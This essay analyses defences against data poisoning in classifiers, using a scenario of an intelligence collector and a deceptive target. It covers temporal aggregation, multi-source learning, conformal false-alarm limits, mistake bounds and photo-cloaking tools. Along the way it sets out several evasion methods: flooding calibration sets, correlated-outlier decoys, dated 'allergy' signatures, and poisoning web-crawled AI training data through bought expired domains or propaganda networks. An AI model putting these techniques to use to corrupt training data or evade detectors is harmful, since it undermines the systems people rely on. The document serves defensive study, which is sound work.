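Every example gets a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker can't set this date directly. It can choose when to send a message, or hold one back and send it later, but it can't place a message in a period before the attack began. Two measures then replace the number of poisoned examples:

earliness = end of collection − first poisoned date + 1

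duration = last poisoned date − first poisoned date + 1

Suppose collection has run for 120 months and the target sent decoys only from month 103 to month 108. The attack's earliness is 18 months and its duration is six. If the target started in month 103 and is still sending decoys, both are 18 months. Withholding honest messages also counts as part of the attack, so the definition covers a target that moves its real business off the tapped channel.

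The collector has to use dates it recorded itself, because the target controls the dates typed into messages and the file dates on any computer it hands over. If a box of "old" letters turns up this month, the collector has to date them to this month.

### One classifier per period

Wang and Feizi's defense, temporal aggregation, is a relative of partition voting that divides the data by date instead of by hash.

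1. Divide the collection into equal periods, such as months.
2. At the end of each period, train one classifier on the latest n periods only. Keep all the earlier classifiers.
3. Classify a new input by a majority vote of the latest k classifiers.

An attack with an earliness of τ periods can only have influenced the last τ classifiers, because the others finished training before it began. Let v be the number of votes for the winning label among the older classifiers and v′ the number for a rival. The attack can't have changed the result if

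v ≥ v′ + τ + t,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. In the worst case, all τ recent classifiers vote for the rival. With two labels, this means that the older classifiers have to supply at least half of all k votes for the winner by themselves.

The theorem also applies to data that has already been poisoned. If changing only the last τ periods turned the clean data into the poisoned data, changing only those periods can turn it back. The collector can therefore conclude that the target's behaviour in those periods didn't affect the answer, whether it sent 1,800 decoys or 180,000.

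An attack of limited duration that may have ended can affect more classifiers. Each classifier trains on n periods, so τ poisoned periods can reach τ + n − 1 classifiers.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published in 41 categories between February 2012 and December 2017. For each of the last 35 months, they classified the headlines with classifiers trained only on earlier months. One classifier trained on the latest of those months was right 54.09% of the time. A vote among 24 classifiers, each trained on one month, was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the result of the vote was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months.

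With 24 voters, no guarantee could have covered more than 12 months, so those figures are close to the maximum. The researchers calculated them from votes on clean data, without staging an attack. Maintaining the method takes little compute, because each month adds one new classifier and the old ones stay unchanged.

### Ten years of messages, eighteen months of decoys

Suppose the collector gathered its 100,000 messages over ten years and the target began sending decoys 18 months ago. All 1,800 decoys then fall in those 18 months, 100 a month. The 200 honest messages are spread over the 102 months before that, about two a month.

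With one classifier per month, 120 classifiers vote, and the target could have influenced 18 of them. A label is safe if at least 60 of the 102 older classifiers choose it (61 if it would lose a tie). But each older classifier was trained on about two messages by the target and 817 ordinary ones, so nearly all of them would label everything ordinary. The headline classifiers, by comparison, had an average of 66 examples per category per month.

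The collector can instead train each classifier on the latest 24 months, which gives the older ones about 47 honest messages each. The first classifier is then ready after two years, and 97 classifiers vote. Longer training windows don't expose more classifiers to an attack that is still going on, since the deception still reaches only the last 18. They would expose more if the target had deceived for 18 months in the middle of the decade and then stopped, because its decoys would have reached 41 classifiers.

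A label needs 49 of the 97 votes, and all 49 must come from classifiers older than the deception.

| Deception began | Classifiers it could reach | Older classifiers | Older classifiers that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ago | 6 | 91 | 49 (54%) |
| 18 months ago | 18 | 79 | 49 (62%) |
| 36 months ago | 36 | 61 | 49 (80%) |
| 48 months ago | 48 | 49 | 49 (100%) |
| 60 months ago | 60 | 37 | impossible |

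The defense needs most of its classifiers to be clean, but it doesn't need most of the messages to be. Decoys make up 90% of the target's class, yet 81% of the classifiers that vote were trained without any.

A collector who knew when the deception began wouldn't need the vote. It could delete the last 18 months of messages and train one classifier on the remaining 200 honest messages and about 83,000 ordinary ones, which is better than splitting them up. The vote is useful when the date is uncertain. For each new message, the collector can work out how long ago the deception would have had to begin to change the answer. If the result is 30 months, the collector can investigate whether the target could have known about the tap that long ago, for instance by finding out who knew about it and when.

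### Deception from the start, and honest change

If the target knew about the tap from the first day, the earliness is 120 months and every classifier has trained on decoys, so the guarantee covers nothing. Examining the messages can't rule this out, just as it couldn't distinguish world A from world B.

Legitimate changes in the data over time cause a different kind of damage. In the HuffPost data, training a single classifier on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month reduced accuracy on world news from 59.00% to 25.56%. Accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%, presumably because the subject changed less and the extra headlines helped. Overall accuracy fell by less than one point, so the average did not reveal either effect.

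Suppose the target changed jobs four years ago and their real writing style has been different since. Of the 97 classifiers, 49 trained only on messages from before the change, and they may well classify a message in the new style as "ordinary". Those 49 votes are a majority, and all 49 classifiers also predate the deception, so the collector gets a certificate for a wrong answer. The theorem guarantees only the answer that the vote would have given without the attack, and a majority of out-of-date classifiers gives the same wrong answer with or without decoys.

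The collector could let only the latest 36 classifiers vote, which would reach back about five years instead of ten. But then the 18 older classifiers in that group would all have to agree, and their label would have to win ties.

### Several sources, some of them hostile

A collector may also have examples from several sources and suspect that some are hostile without knowing which. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study N sources that each supply m labelled examples. The honest ones draw their examples from the same distribution. The adversary controls a fraction β of the sources, sees all the data, knows the learning method and can replace everything its sources supply. (The paper calls this fraction α.)

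Their learner compares sources rather than examples. The distance between two sources is the largest difference in error that any one classifier, from the family the learner may choose from, has on the two datasets:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h of |errorᵢ(h) − errorⱼ(h)|.

The learner keeps each source whose data is within a set distance of the data from at least half of the other sources, then pools the kept sources and trains on them as usual. If fewer than half of the sources are hostile, every kept source is close to at least one honest source, so training on it can't do much harm. The honest sources are kept because large samples from the same distribution are similar.

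Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the resulting error exceeds the best achievable error by an amount on the order of

1/√((1 − β)Nm) + β/√m,

ignoring logarithms. This shrinks to zero as each source supplies more examples. By contrast, when an adversary can corrupt a fixed share of one undivided dataset, some error remains however much data there is, as Kearns and Li showed.

The difference comes from knowing which examples arrived together. If the learner merges all the sources first, then for some distributions its error exceeds β/(8(1 − β)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however large the sources are. If 40% of the sources are hostile, that threshold is about 8%. However many sources of the same size are added, an error on the order of β/m can remain.

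For ten sources of 200 messages each, three of them hostile, the formula gives 0.048, compared with 0.071 for one honest source alone. This suggests that an honest party gains by pooling its data even when some sources are hostile. With the constants from the proof, however, the bound on the excess error is above 90 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Reducing the same terms to ten points would take about 17,500 messages from each source.

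The assumption that honest sources are alike is also strong for messages, since a person's letters to a sister and orders to a supplier are quite different even when both are honest. Konstantinov and colleagues cite Qiao's result that when honest sources cover different kinds of input, a learner can robustly learn a separate rule for each source but not one rule for all of them.

A collector could treat each of its ten years of data as a separate source. Eighteen months of deception would affect two of those years, or 20%, so the filter could reject them even if the starting date is unknown. But each of the earlier years has only about 24 messages from the target, too few to tell an unusual honest year from a dishonest one.

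### Ten channels, one author

Suppose the collector counts thirteen sources, but the target runs ten of them and writes all ten in the same invented style. Each of those ten has nine close neighbours among the other twelve and passes the filter, while each of the three honest sources has only two and fails. The learner then discards all the honest data and trains on the decoys.

If the collector counts the ten channels as one source, there are four sources, and only the target's is hostile. The target's source fails because it isn't close to any of the other three, while each honest source passes because it is close to two of the other three. The messages are the same as before and only the count has changed. The count has to follow the same rule as in the per-class audit.

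The same goes for ten friends who each pass on a letter from the target. The theorem holds even if hostile sources collude, but only if they are a minority, and the collector has to establish that from evidence outside the data. An earlier method by Konstantinov and Lampert relies on a trusted subset instead of an honest majority, so the collector has to be sure the subset is clean.

The same problem affects data from the web. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommend in *AI Data Security* (2025) that developers who train on crawled pages rely on consensus, for example by using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes an attack more expensive, but it depends on the websites having different owners. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites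 and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Later research found that popular chatbots cited its domains. Attackers can also buy expired web domains, which, according to the NSA, can give them enough control of some datasets to poison them for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60.

### Checking messages against events

Evidence other than messages can be harder to fake than another message. Suppose every message in the target's class announces a delivery, and the collector can watch the warehouse. Suppose also that 90% of honestly announced deliveries arrive, and that 5% of invented announcements happen to coincide with a real delivery.

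| | Delivery arrived | No delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 180 | 20 |
| Decoys | 90 | 1,710 |
| Poisoned share | 33% | 99% |

Most of the 270 messages with a matching delivery are clean, although 90% of the whole class is poison. Filters that need a clean majority are useless on the whole class but might work on these messages. To prevent this, the target would have to raise the number of decoys with a matching delivery from 90 to 180. It would need to arrange about 95 deliveries to gain those 90 matches, because a few of the decoys would have matched a real delivery anyway. Unlike writing a decoy, which takes a minute, arranging a delivery costs money.

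The collector can use the same split to test features. If a phrase occurs in every decoy and in no honest message, it will appear in 33% of the confirmed messages and 99% of the others, and the collector should distrust it. But a phrase that the target puts in every message, true or false, occurs in 100% of both groups, so the check can't show whether it is a habit or a trigger.

Events can also correct labels, though less reliably. If an account in the ordinary class announces a delivery that then reaches the target's warehouse, the writer knew the target's business. The writer may be the target, an employee or the supplier, so the event is a reason to investigate the account rather than relabel it.

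Only messages about something observable can be confirmed, so a classifier trained on the confirmed messages will learn how the target writes about deliveries and little else.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar check for trained models, which compares their predictions with an outside store of knowledge, such as a database of biomedical facts, and flags implausible ones. This works for medicine because the facts don't come from whoever poisoned the data, but the collector has no comparable reference work on the target.

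### Official guidance on provenance

Six agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK produced the NSA's guide. It advises organisations to use data from authoritative sources where possible, log how data move through a system, and keep a signed ledger that allows additions but no undetected changes. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anybody alters the file, and digital signatures on the original data and every revision.

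Like the signed records in the audit, these measures protect data from tampering by outsiders but not by the target. The advice on authoritative sources doesn't help either, because the target is the only authority on how it writes.

The ledger would still be useful for dates. If the collector enters each message on arrival, nobody can backdate a decoy later, and the entries can serve as the birth dates that temporal aggregation needs. The guide recommends the ledger for tracing changes and doesn't mention this use, but it does apply a similar idea to Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, and by one estimate could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The NSA recommends taking snapshots at random times, or freezing edits while reviewers catch up, so that an attacker has to control a page for longer. This would do little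 against the target, which has controlled its own channel for ten years.

The guide doesn't discuss a source that is both authentic and hostile. Its closest advice, on deliberately inaccurate information, includes fact-checking and comparing sources. It also warns that content credentials (signed records of a file's origin and edits) don't by themselves show whether the content is true. When the poisoned examples are few, it suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber them, but the collector has no more clean messages from the target to add.

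Its advice on sudden changes is riskier to follow here. It treats gradual changes as more likely to be drift, the natural movement of data over time, and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. A jump from two messages a month to 100 would stand out, but a new job can also change someone's writing in a week, and a patient target can introduce its decoys over several years. In those cases, a collector who followed the rule would suspect the change caused by the new job and accept the decoys.

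A second guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), covers AI supply chains. It includes questions for organisations about where they get their training data and how they make sure the data are high-quality and unbiased, and it refers them to the NSA's guide for more on managing data. It classes low-quality and biased data as risks that involve no intentional attack. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a revised and expanded version with agencies from seven other countries.

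## Limiting false alarms when only the other class is clean

The collector can guarantee very little about recognising the target, because the target wrote the examples. But it also has 98,000 ordinary messages, few or none of which the target wrote, and these are enough to cap the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary messages wrongly flagged.

Most classifiers compute a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The decoys influence the score, but the collector can set the threshold using only the scores of ordinary messages. Suppose it holds back 9,999 ordinary messages, called the calibration set, trains on everything else and then scores the held-back messages. A new ordinary message comes from the same source as these 9,999, so it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the ranking and has a 10 in 10,000 chance of landing in the top ten. If the classifier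 raises an alarm only for messages that outscore the tenth-highest calibration message, its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000 on average.

This argument holds whatever the score measures. A target that wrote all 2,000 messages in its class could make the score useless, but new ordinary messages would still outrank old ones no more often than chance.

### Two ways to set the threshold

The first procedure uses conformal p-values. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the standard version.

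1. Train a scoring rule in which higher scores mean "more like the target", then freeze it.
2. Score the n calibration messages.
3. For a new message with score s, compute p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if p is at most λ, the chosen limit on false alarms.

An ordinary message gets a p-value of λ or less with probability at most λ. That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the collector might have drawn, so the probability for the set it actually drew may be higher than λ.

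Neyman–Pearson classification explicitly accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes a procedure that works with any method that produces a score.

1. Train and freeze a scoring rule as before.
2. Choose the limit λ and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds λ.
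3. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest. For each rank k, compute

   v(k) = Σ from j = k to n of (n choose j) (1 − λ)^j λ^(n−j).

4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and raise an alarm for any message that outscores the k-th calibration message.

Here v(k) is the largest possible chance that a threshold at rank k breaks the limit. A share λ of all ordinary messages would score above the ideal cut-off. The k-th score falls below that cut-off only if at least k of the n calibration messages score below it, and v(k) is the probability that this happens.

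Tong and colleagues showed that the tolerance matters by simulating 1,000 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of its ordinary examples. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

The guarantee also holds when the size of the target's class changes. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a classifier that minimises total errors has a false-alarm rate of 25.7% when the unprotected class is twice as common as the protected one, while a threshold set on the protected class alone keeps the rate at 5%. So the target can't raise the false-alarm rate just by sending more messages.

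### Fifty false alarms a day

With 9,999 calibration messages and a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000, the conformal rule puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The Neyman–Pearson rule with a tolerance of 5% puts it at the fifth-highest. The table assumes the classifier processes 50,000 ordinary messages a day.

| | Conformal | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm requires a score above the | tenth-highest | fifth-highest |
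| False alarms a day, on average | 50 | 25 |
| Range for 90% of calibration sets | 27–79 | 10–46 |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 3% |

The ranges come from a result used in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021). Across calibration sets, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)λ rounded down, or 10 here. Its relative spread is roughly 1/√(nλ), or about 32%. Cutting that to 10% would take 100,000 calibration messages, slightly more than the whole ordinary class.

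At a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000, the conformal rule can't raise any alarm with fewer than 999 calibration messages, and the Neyman–Pearson rule needs at least 2,995.

Fifty false alarms may still be too many. If the target sends five of the day's 50,000 messages and the classifier catches all five, ten of every eleven alarms are false. Bates and colleagues show that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the messages with the k smallest p-values.

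This is nearly useless for the collector, because a rare target is hard to pick out of heavy traffic even with a good score. With q = 10% and m = 50,000, the smallest possible p-value, 1 in 10,000, is low enough only if the procedure reports at least 50 messages at once. Reporting five would again require about 100,000 calibration messages.

### What the calibration set must be like

The scoring rule has to be final before calibration starts. A model tends to give low scores to ordinary messages it was trained on, so calibrating on those messages would put the threshold too low. The collector also can't adjust the model based on the calibration results and then reuse the same 9,999 messages.

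The messages should also be independent, a requirement that Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. If 9,999 messages come from only 300 people, they hold much less information than 9,999 independent messages would, and the true range is wider than the table shows.

The target must not have entered the calibration set, but breaking this condition does less damage to the cap than one might expect. A lemma in Bashari and colleagues' paper gives the effect. If the target wrote m of the n messages and all of them score below the threshold, the limit on the average false-alarm rate rises from λ to at most

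λ × (n + 1) / (n − m + 1).

A target that wrote 1,000 of the 9,999 could raise the average from 50 false alarms a day to about 56. The target would have to write half of the set to double the average.

Hiding takes much less effort. If ten of the target's messages are in the calibration set and have the ten highest scores, a later message has to outscore one of them to raise an alarm. About 100 such messages from an unlinked account, spread through the ordinary class, would put ten in the calibration set on average. Both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate would then fall to almost zero. Bashari and colleagues saw a milder, accidental form of this on nine datasets, where outliers in the calibration data made the detector too cautious about raising alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds the same problem in the Neyman–Pearson procedure when labels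 are wrong, and corrects for it with a lower threshold.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration messages in case the target wrote them raises the false-alarm rate if it didn't. Deleting the top ten, for example, moves the threshold down to what was the 19th-highest score and nearly doubles the rate. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers, which keeps the rate approximately under control. The collector would have to find out who wrote 50 messages, which is feasible but takes more than reading them.

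### When ordinary traffic changes

The calibration messages must resemble the traffic that the classifier will read, and the target can exploit changes it anticipates. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) studied how an attacker can trick a system that writes worm signatures into blocking normal traffic. Defenders had proposed rejecting any new signature that matched too much of a store of normal traffic.

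An attacker can use dates to get past a check against stored traffic. CNN's web addresses contained the publication date, so the attacker sends fake worms containing a date a few days ahead. The resulting signature passes because it matches almost nothing in the stored traffic, but when that date arrives, it blocks the day's news pages. Chung and Mok crawled the site in early 2007 and estimated that such a signature would give a visitor up to a 20% chance of hitting a blocked page by noon. When the stored traffic was a week old, seven signatures raised the estimate to between 25% and 30%.

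The target could do this with a sports final or an election. A few months before the event, when hardly anyone else mentions the names involved, it fills its decoys with them, and the classifier learns to associate these names with the target. The calibration set contains none of them, so the threshold looks safe until other people start writing about the event and trigger false alarms.

Recalibrating every week on recent messages limits the damage. However, a target that has learned about the classifier can plant messages in recent traffic, and Chung and Mok point out that the usual protection is to use old traffic. Mixing a month of traffic doesn't solve this, because a date that appears in 20% of one day's requests appears in less than 1% of the month's.

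Another attack uses many signatures, each of which blocks too little traffic to be rejected. A collector can create the same problem without an attacker by running a separate classifier for each of 200 targets. If each classifier is capped at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, together they may flag up to 20% of ordinary messages.

### Misses, and the Bayes learner

A classifier that never raises an alarm meets every limit on false alarms, so meeting the limit is no evidence that a classifier recognises anyone. Tong and colleagues note that more training data improves the miss rate without affecting the limit. Bad training data can likewise ruin the miss rate while the limit still holds.

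Polygraph's Bayes learner scores traffic by multiplying together how much more common each string is in worms than in ordinary traffic. *Paragraph* compares setting its threshold on ordinary traffic with a more intuitive choice, the highest threshold that still catches every worm sample collected so far. Spurious strings raise the scores of all those samples and so raise the intuitive threshold, and a worm that later drops one of the strings scores below it. A threshold set on ordinary traffic doesn't move, provided the spurious strings don't occur there, so dropping them only returns the worm to the score it would have had without them.

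The correlated-outlier attack, which did defeat this learner, uses strings that occur together in ordinary traffic. *Paragraph* also considers an attacker who can add samples that don't contain the worm's exploit, which makes the attack much easier. The target's decoys are like those samples because they needn't share anything with its honest messages.

Suppose ten freight-trade terms appear together in 5% of ordinary messages, and the target puts all ten in each of its 1,800 decoys and none in its 200 honest messages. Each term then occurs in 90% of the target's class and 5% of the ordinary class, so it multiplies a message's score by 18. A real freight agent's message with all ten terms scores 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. A habit of the target's that appears in every honest message, no decoys and 1% of ordinary messages occurs in 10% of the target's class, so it multiplies the score by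 10. An honest message would need 13 such habits to score higher than the freight agent's message.

Like the worm's defenders, the collector has to choose between false alarms on 5% of ordinary traffic and missing the target. A false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000 rules out the first option. The threshold then has to be above the freight agents' scores, so the classifier misses every honest message with fewer than 13 of those habits.

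A network might learn that the ten terms occur together and count them as roughly one term. Newsome and his co-authors expect the attack to work on some learners that don't assume independence, but they tested only learners that assume it.

### Loading the alarms onto one group

Suppose instead that freight agents send only 40 of the 50,000 messages a day, or 0.08%. Because this is under the 0.1% limit, the threshold can stay below their scores. The classifier then flags all 40 of their messages every day and about ten from everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is within the limit at 0.1%, but the rate for freight agents is 100%.

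*Paragraph* describes this as a targeted denial of service. For example, a spammer could fill its messages with the words of a typical job offer, and the filter would then block real job offers.

Conformal guarantees allow this because they hold on average over a population. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that exact guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures that guarantee a rate within a group chosen in advance, if the group is large.

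Freight agents send 0.08% of traffic, so the calibration set would contain about eight of their messages. With eight messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9. A separate false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000 for freight agents would therefore mean never flagging anyone who writes like one, and the target could avoid detection by imitating them.

A check that takes less work is to read the ten calibration messages with the highest scores. In this example, about eight of them would come from freight agents, which should make a collector suspicious. The collector could then look in the target's class for the reason before anyone acted on an alarm. The check will miss a group so small that none of its messages reached the calibration set.

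### Training on the ordinary class alone

Since the cap holds for any scoring rule, the collector could leave out the target's class and train a model only on ordinary messages. This model, called an anomaly detector or one-class classifier, would give high scores to messages unlike those it was trained on. Conformal p-values turn its scores into alarms in the same way.

The decoys then have no effect, even if the target wrote all 2,000 messages to mislead. As usual, this requires one classifier for every target. The method flags the most unusual 0.1% of messages, so it will miss a target that writes like everybody else, and most of the messages it flags will come from harmless people with unusual jobs, hobbies or spelling.

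How much leaving out the target's class hurts detection depends on how well that class represents the target. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on some labelled anomalies, measuring how many anomalies each caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The labelled anomalies improved detection of some kinds of anomaly, but reduced it when they were unlike the ones the detector later had to find. Nobody had chosen these examples to mislead the detector, so a target that does should be able to cause more harm.

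In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier trained with only blue digits as examples of anomalies learned to treat blueness as the sign of an anomaly. It then did badly on equally abnormal digits in other colours. Decoys about an invented shipment could similarly teach a classifier to look for shipments.

If the target's class is honest, though, ignoring it discards the only examples of how the target writes. The collector can train both a model that uses the class and an anomaly detector that ignores it, without knowing whether the class is honest. Each gets half of the false-alarm limit and raises an alarm when it scores a message above the fifth-highest score it gave a calibration message. Together they still raise no more than 50 false alarms a day on average. The anomaly detector catches the same messages even if decoys ruin the model that trained on them.

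## Correcting the model after missed detections

Calibrating on ordinary messages limits false alarms but doesn't reduce missed detections. A classifier that misses the target can improve if someone gives the collector the correct label after each mistake. Theorists have worked out how many mistakes this takes, and their guarantee doesn't require a clean majority or even one honest example in the original training set.

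### Counting mistakes

In each round of the mistake-bound model, an adversary who knows the learner's method chooses a message. The learner labels it, then gets the correct label and may revise its rule. The mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can cause over any number of rounds.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, applied this model to worm signatures. They assume the true signature is a set of n features, all of which a malicious sample must have. The adversary adds look-alikes for each feature, leaving the learner with r equally plausible candidates, including the right one. If every genuine message from the target shows ten habits, and the look-alikes leave 100 candidates for each, then n = 10, r = 100, and there are 10²⁰ possible signatures.

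An adversary can force any deterministic learner, one that makes no random choices, into at least n log r mistakes when there are n habits with r candidates each. Suppose there are ten habits with 100 candidates each, and a message contains every candidate for nine of them but only 50 for the tenth. Answering "target" is wrong if the true habit is among the missing 50, and answering "ordinary" is wrong if it is among the 50 present. Either mistake leaves the learner with 50 candidates. Because the adversary can predict a deterministic learner's answers, it can choose habits in advance that make all of them wrong. Cutting 100 candidates to one takes about 6.6 halvings, so ten habits give about 66 mistakes. Answering at random avoids at most half of these.

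The Winnow algorithm comes close to this minimum. As the computer scientist Rocco Servedio describes it, Winnow gives every feature a positive weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. It changes the weights only after a mistake. After a false alarm it divides the weights of the features that were present by a fixed factor, and after a miss it multiplies them by the same factor. Winnow is good at learning rules that any one of several features can satisfy, but a signature requires all of its features. The learner can get around this by treating the absence of each habit as a feature, since a message isn't the target's if any of the ten habits is missing.

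Winnow makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, or roughly 100 here, because multiplication quickly shrinks the weights of irrelevant features. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, by Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, compares it with the Perceptron, an older algorithm that adds to its weights and subtracts from them. The number of mistakes an adversary can force on the Perceptron grows in proportion to the number of candidate features. Doubling the 1,000 candidates would roughly double the Perceptron's mistakes but add only about ten to Winnow's bound.

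### What it costs to avoid false alarms

About half of the test messages in the halving argument may have to be ordinary ones. A worm's author can supply these by sending harmless traffic, but the target can't write messages that are truly someone else's. The target doesn't need to if the collector refuses to risk any false alarms.

A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to require all 1,000 candidate features, because any of them might be part of the true signature. The attacker can then use the dropped red herring attack, leaving out one spurious feature at a time, to force n(r − 1) = 990 misses.

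| Learner | Mistakes an adversary can force | With n = 10 and r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no limit on either error | n log r | 66 |
| Randomised, no limit on either error | ½ n log r | 33 on average |
| No false alarms | n(r − 1) | 990 misses |
| Fewer than 5 false alarms | (n − 5)(r − 1) | 495 misses |
| No misses | rⁿ − 1 | 10²⁰ false alarms |
| Fewer than 4 misses | r^(n/5) − 1 | 9,999 false alarms |

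Avoiding misses is far harder than avoiding false alarms because, as Venkataraman and colleagues explain, a malicious sample reveals much more about the signature than a benign one. A genuine message from the target has all ten habits, so every feature it lacks is spurious. An ordinary message with one candidate for each habit rules out only one of the 10²⁰ combinations.

The cap of 1 false alarm in 1,000 is less strict than a ban, because it applies only to ordinary traffic that actually occurs. Venkataraman and colleagues also consider a learner that only has to be right about malicious samples and about traffic that regularly occurs. The minimum number of mistakes then depends on the overlap ratio d, the fraction of the true signature's features that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that add up weighted features, this minimum falls to the logarithm of r to the base 1/d.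 If ordinary writers never combine more than five of the target's ten habits, d is 0.5 and an adversary can be sure of forcing only about seven mistakes. If they combine nine of the ten, it can force about 44. These are lower limits, so a learner may make more than seven mistakes even when d is low, but a target with an unusual mix of habits should be easier to learn than one that writes like everybody else.

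### How a collector learns of a miss

The learner makes a finite number of mistakes because each one gives it correct information about a signature that doesn't change. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that without these conditions the learner may never converge.

Worm defenders can get correct labels by monitoring the computer under attack, but a missed message sits among 50,000 ordinary ones from the same day, and nobody has a reason to look at it. The collector may learn of it if the police seize a phone, an informant talks or another service recognises the writer. An unexpected delivery shows that the collector missed something, but not which message. Intelligence services have little reason to publish how often they learn of their misses, so any estimate of the rate is a guess.

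The time needed to correct the model depends heavily on the share of misses the collector discovers. Suppose the target sends five messages a day and the collector allows no false alarms. If the collector discovers every miss at once, the 990 corrections take 198 days. If it discovers one miss in ten at random, the target can use each trick about ten times before the trick stops working, and the corrections take more than five years. At one in 100, they take 54 years. The collector could look for misses by investigating random unflagged messages, but if only five in 50,000 come from the target, it would have to establish who wrote about 10,000 messages to find one of the target's.

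False alarms are much easier to find than missed detections, because somebody looks into alarms. The collector will therefore correct mostly false alarms. A learner corrected almost only for false alarms raises alarms less and less often, and so misses more.

The counts also depend on the learner updating after every mistake. If the collector retrains once a month, the target can use each trick about 150 times.

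The strict learner permanently removes any feature that is absent from a confirmed message. An informant working for the target could therefore eliminate all ten habits by handing over one forged "missed" message that contains none of them. The target can do the same without forgery by writing one message without its usual habits and letting the collector find it, and the label will be correct.

That message breaks the other condition, that the signature stays fixed, because a person, unlike a worm, can replace any habit. Each new habit hidden among 100 candidates makes the strict learner miss another 99 messages, which takes about 20 days at five messages a day. A target who replaces one habit every 20 days would keep that learner permanently behind, even if the collector discovered every miss immediately.

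### Cloaked photographs

In the mistake-bound model, only the learner can change its behaviour. Face recognition research has studied the case where both sides can. Cloaking tools alter a person's photographs so that a model trained on them learns an incorrect representation of that person, whereas unlearnable photographs are meant to prevent a model from learning anything from them.

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) described a tool that adds a small alteration, or cloak, to each of a user's photographs. The tool picks another person whose photographs have representations very different from the user's, then adjusts the pixels of each user photograph to move its representation towards that person's. A limit on visible change keeps the cloak almost invisible. A model trained on the cloaked photographs links the user's name to the wrong region of the representation space, so it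 mistakes an unaltered photograph of the user for one of somebody else.

Shan and colleagues argue that cloaking defeats outlier detection because it poisons a whole class and removes "the correct baseline". In their tests, at least 95% of unaltered photographs went unrecognised, even when the model builder used a different network from the user's. Protection was 68% when the model covered two people and above 99% when it covered more than six. Cloaking works only if the user's real face falls closer to another person's region than to the false one, which is more likely when the model covers more people. In a message classifier, the 98,000 ordinary messages probably have the same effect as having many people does in a face recogniser.

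In Fawkes, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training photographs were unaltered. The target's class has 10% honest messages, so the adversary is below that threshold, but not by much. Fawkes can restore much of the protection with a second account, whose photographs show someone else but have representations close to those of the user's real face. The training data then contains similar examples under two names. With such an account, protection stayed above 87% while less than 31% of the photographs were unaltered. The equivalent for the target would be an unlinked account that writes in the target's genuine style, because the collector would file those messages in the ordinary class.

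Estimates of this dependence vary. Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Ulixes* that Fawkes loses almost half of its effect when a third of the training photographs are unaltered, a less steep decline than in Shan and colleagues' own test.

Commercial systems gave conflicting results. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and none recognised the co-author in 32 unaltered photographs. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected in *LowKey* that this test was far too small and that large systems don't train on each person's photographs. Such systems compare a new photograph with a stored gallery and return the closest matches. A police force may also accept a list of 50 candidates.

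LowKey moves each stored photograph away from its original representation in four networks at once, both with and without blurring. Its developers tested it on 100 of 530 people, and in the Amazon test the gallery also held a million photographs of strangers. The table shows how often each service still identified a protected person.

| Stored photographs | Amazon, best match | Amazon, among 50 matches | Microsoft, best match |
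|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered by Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
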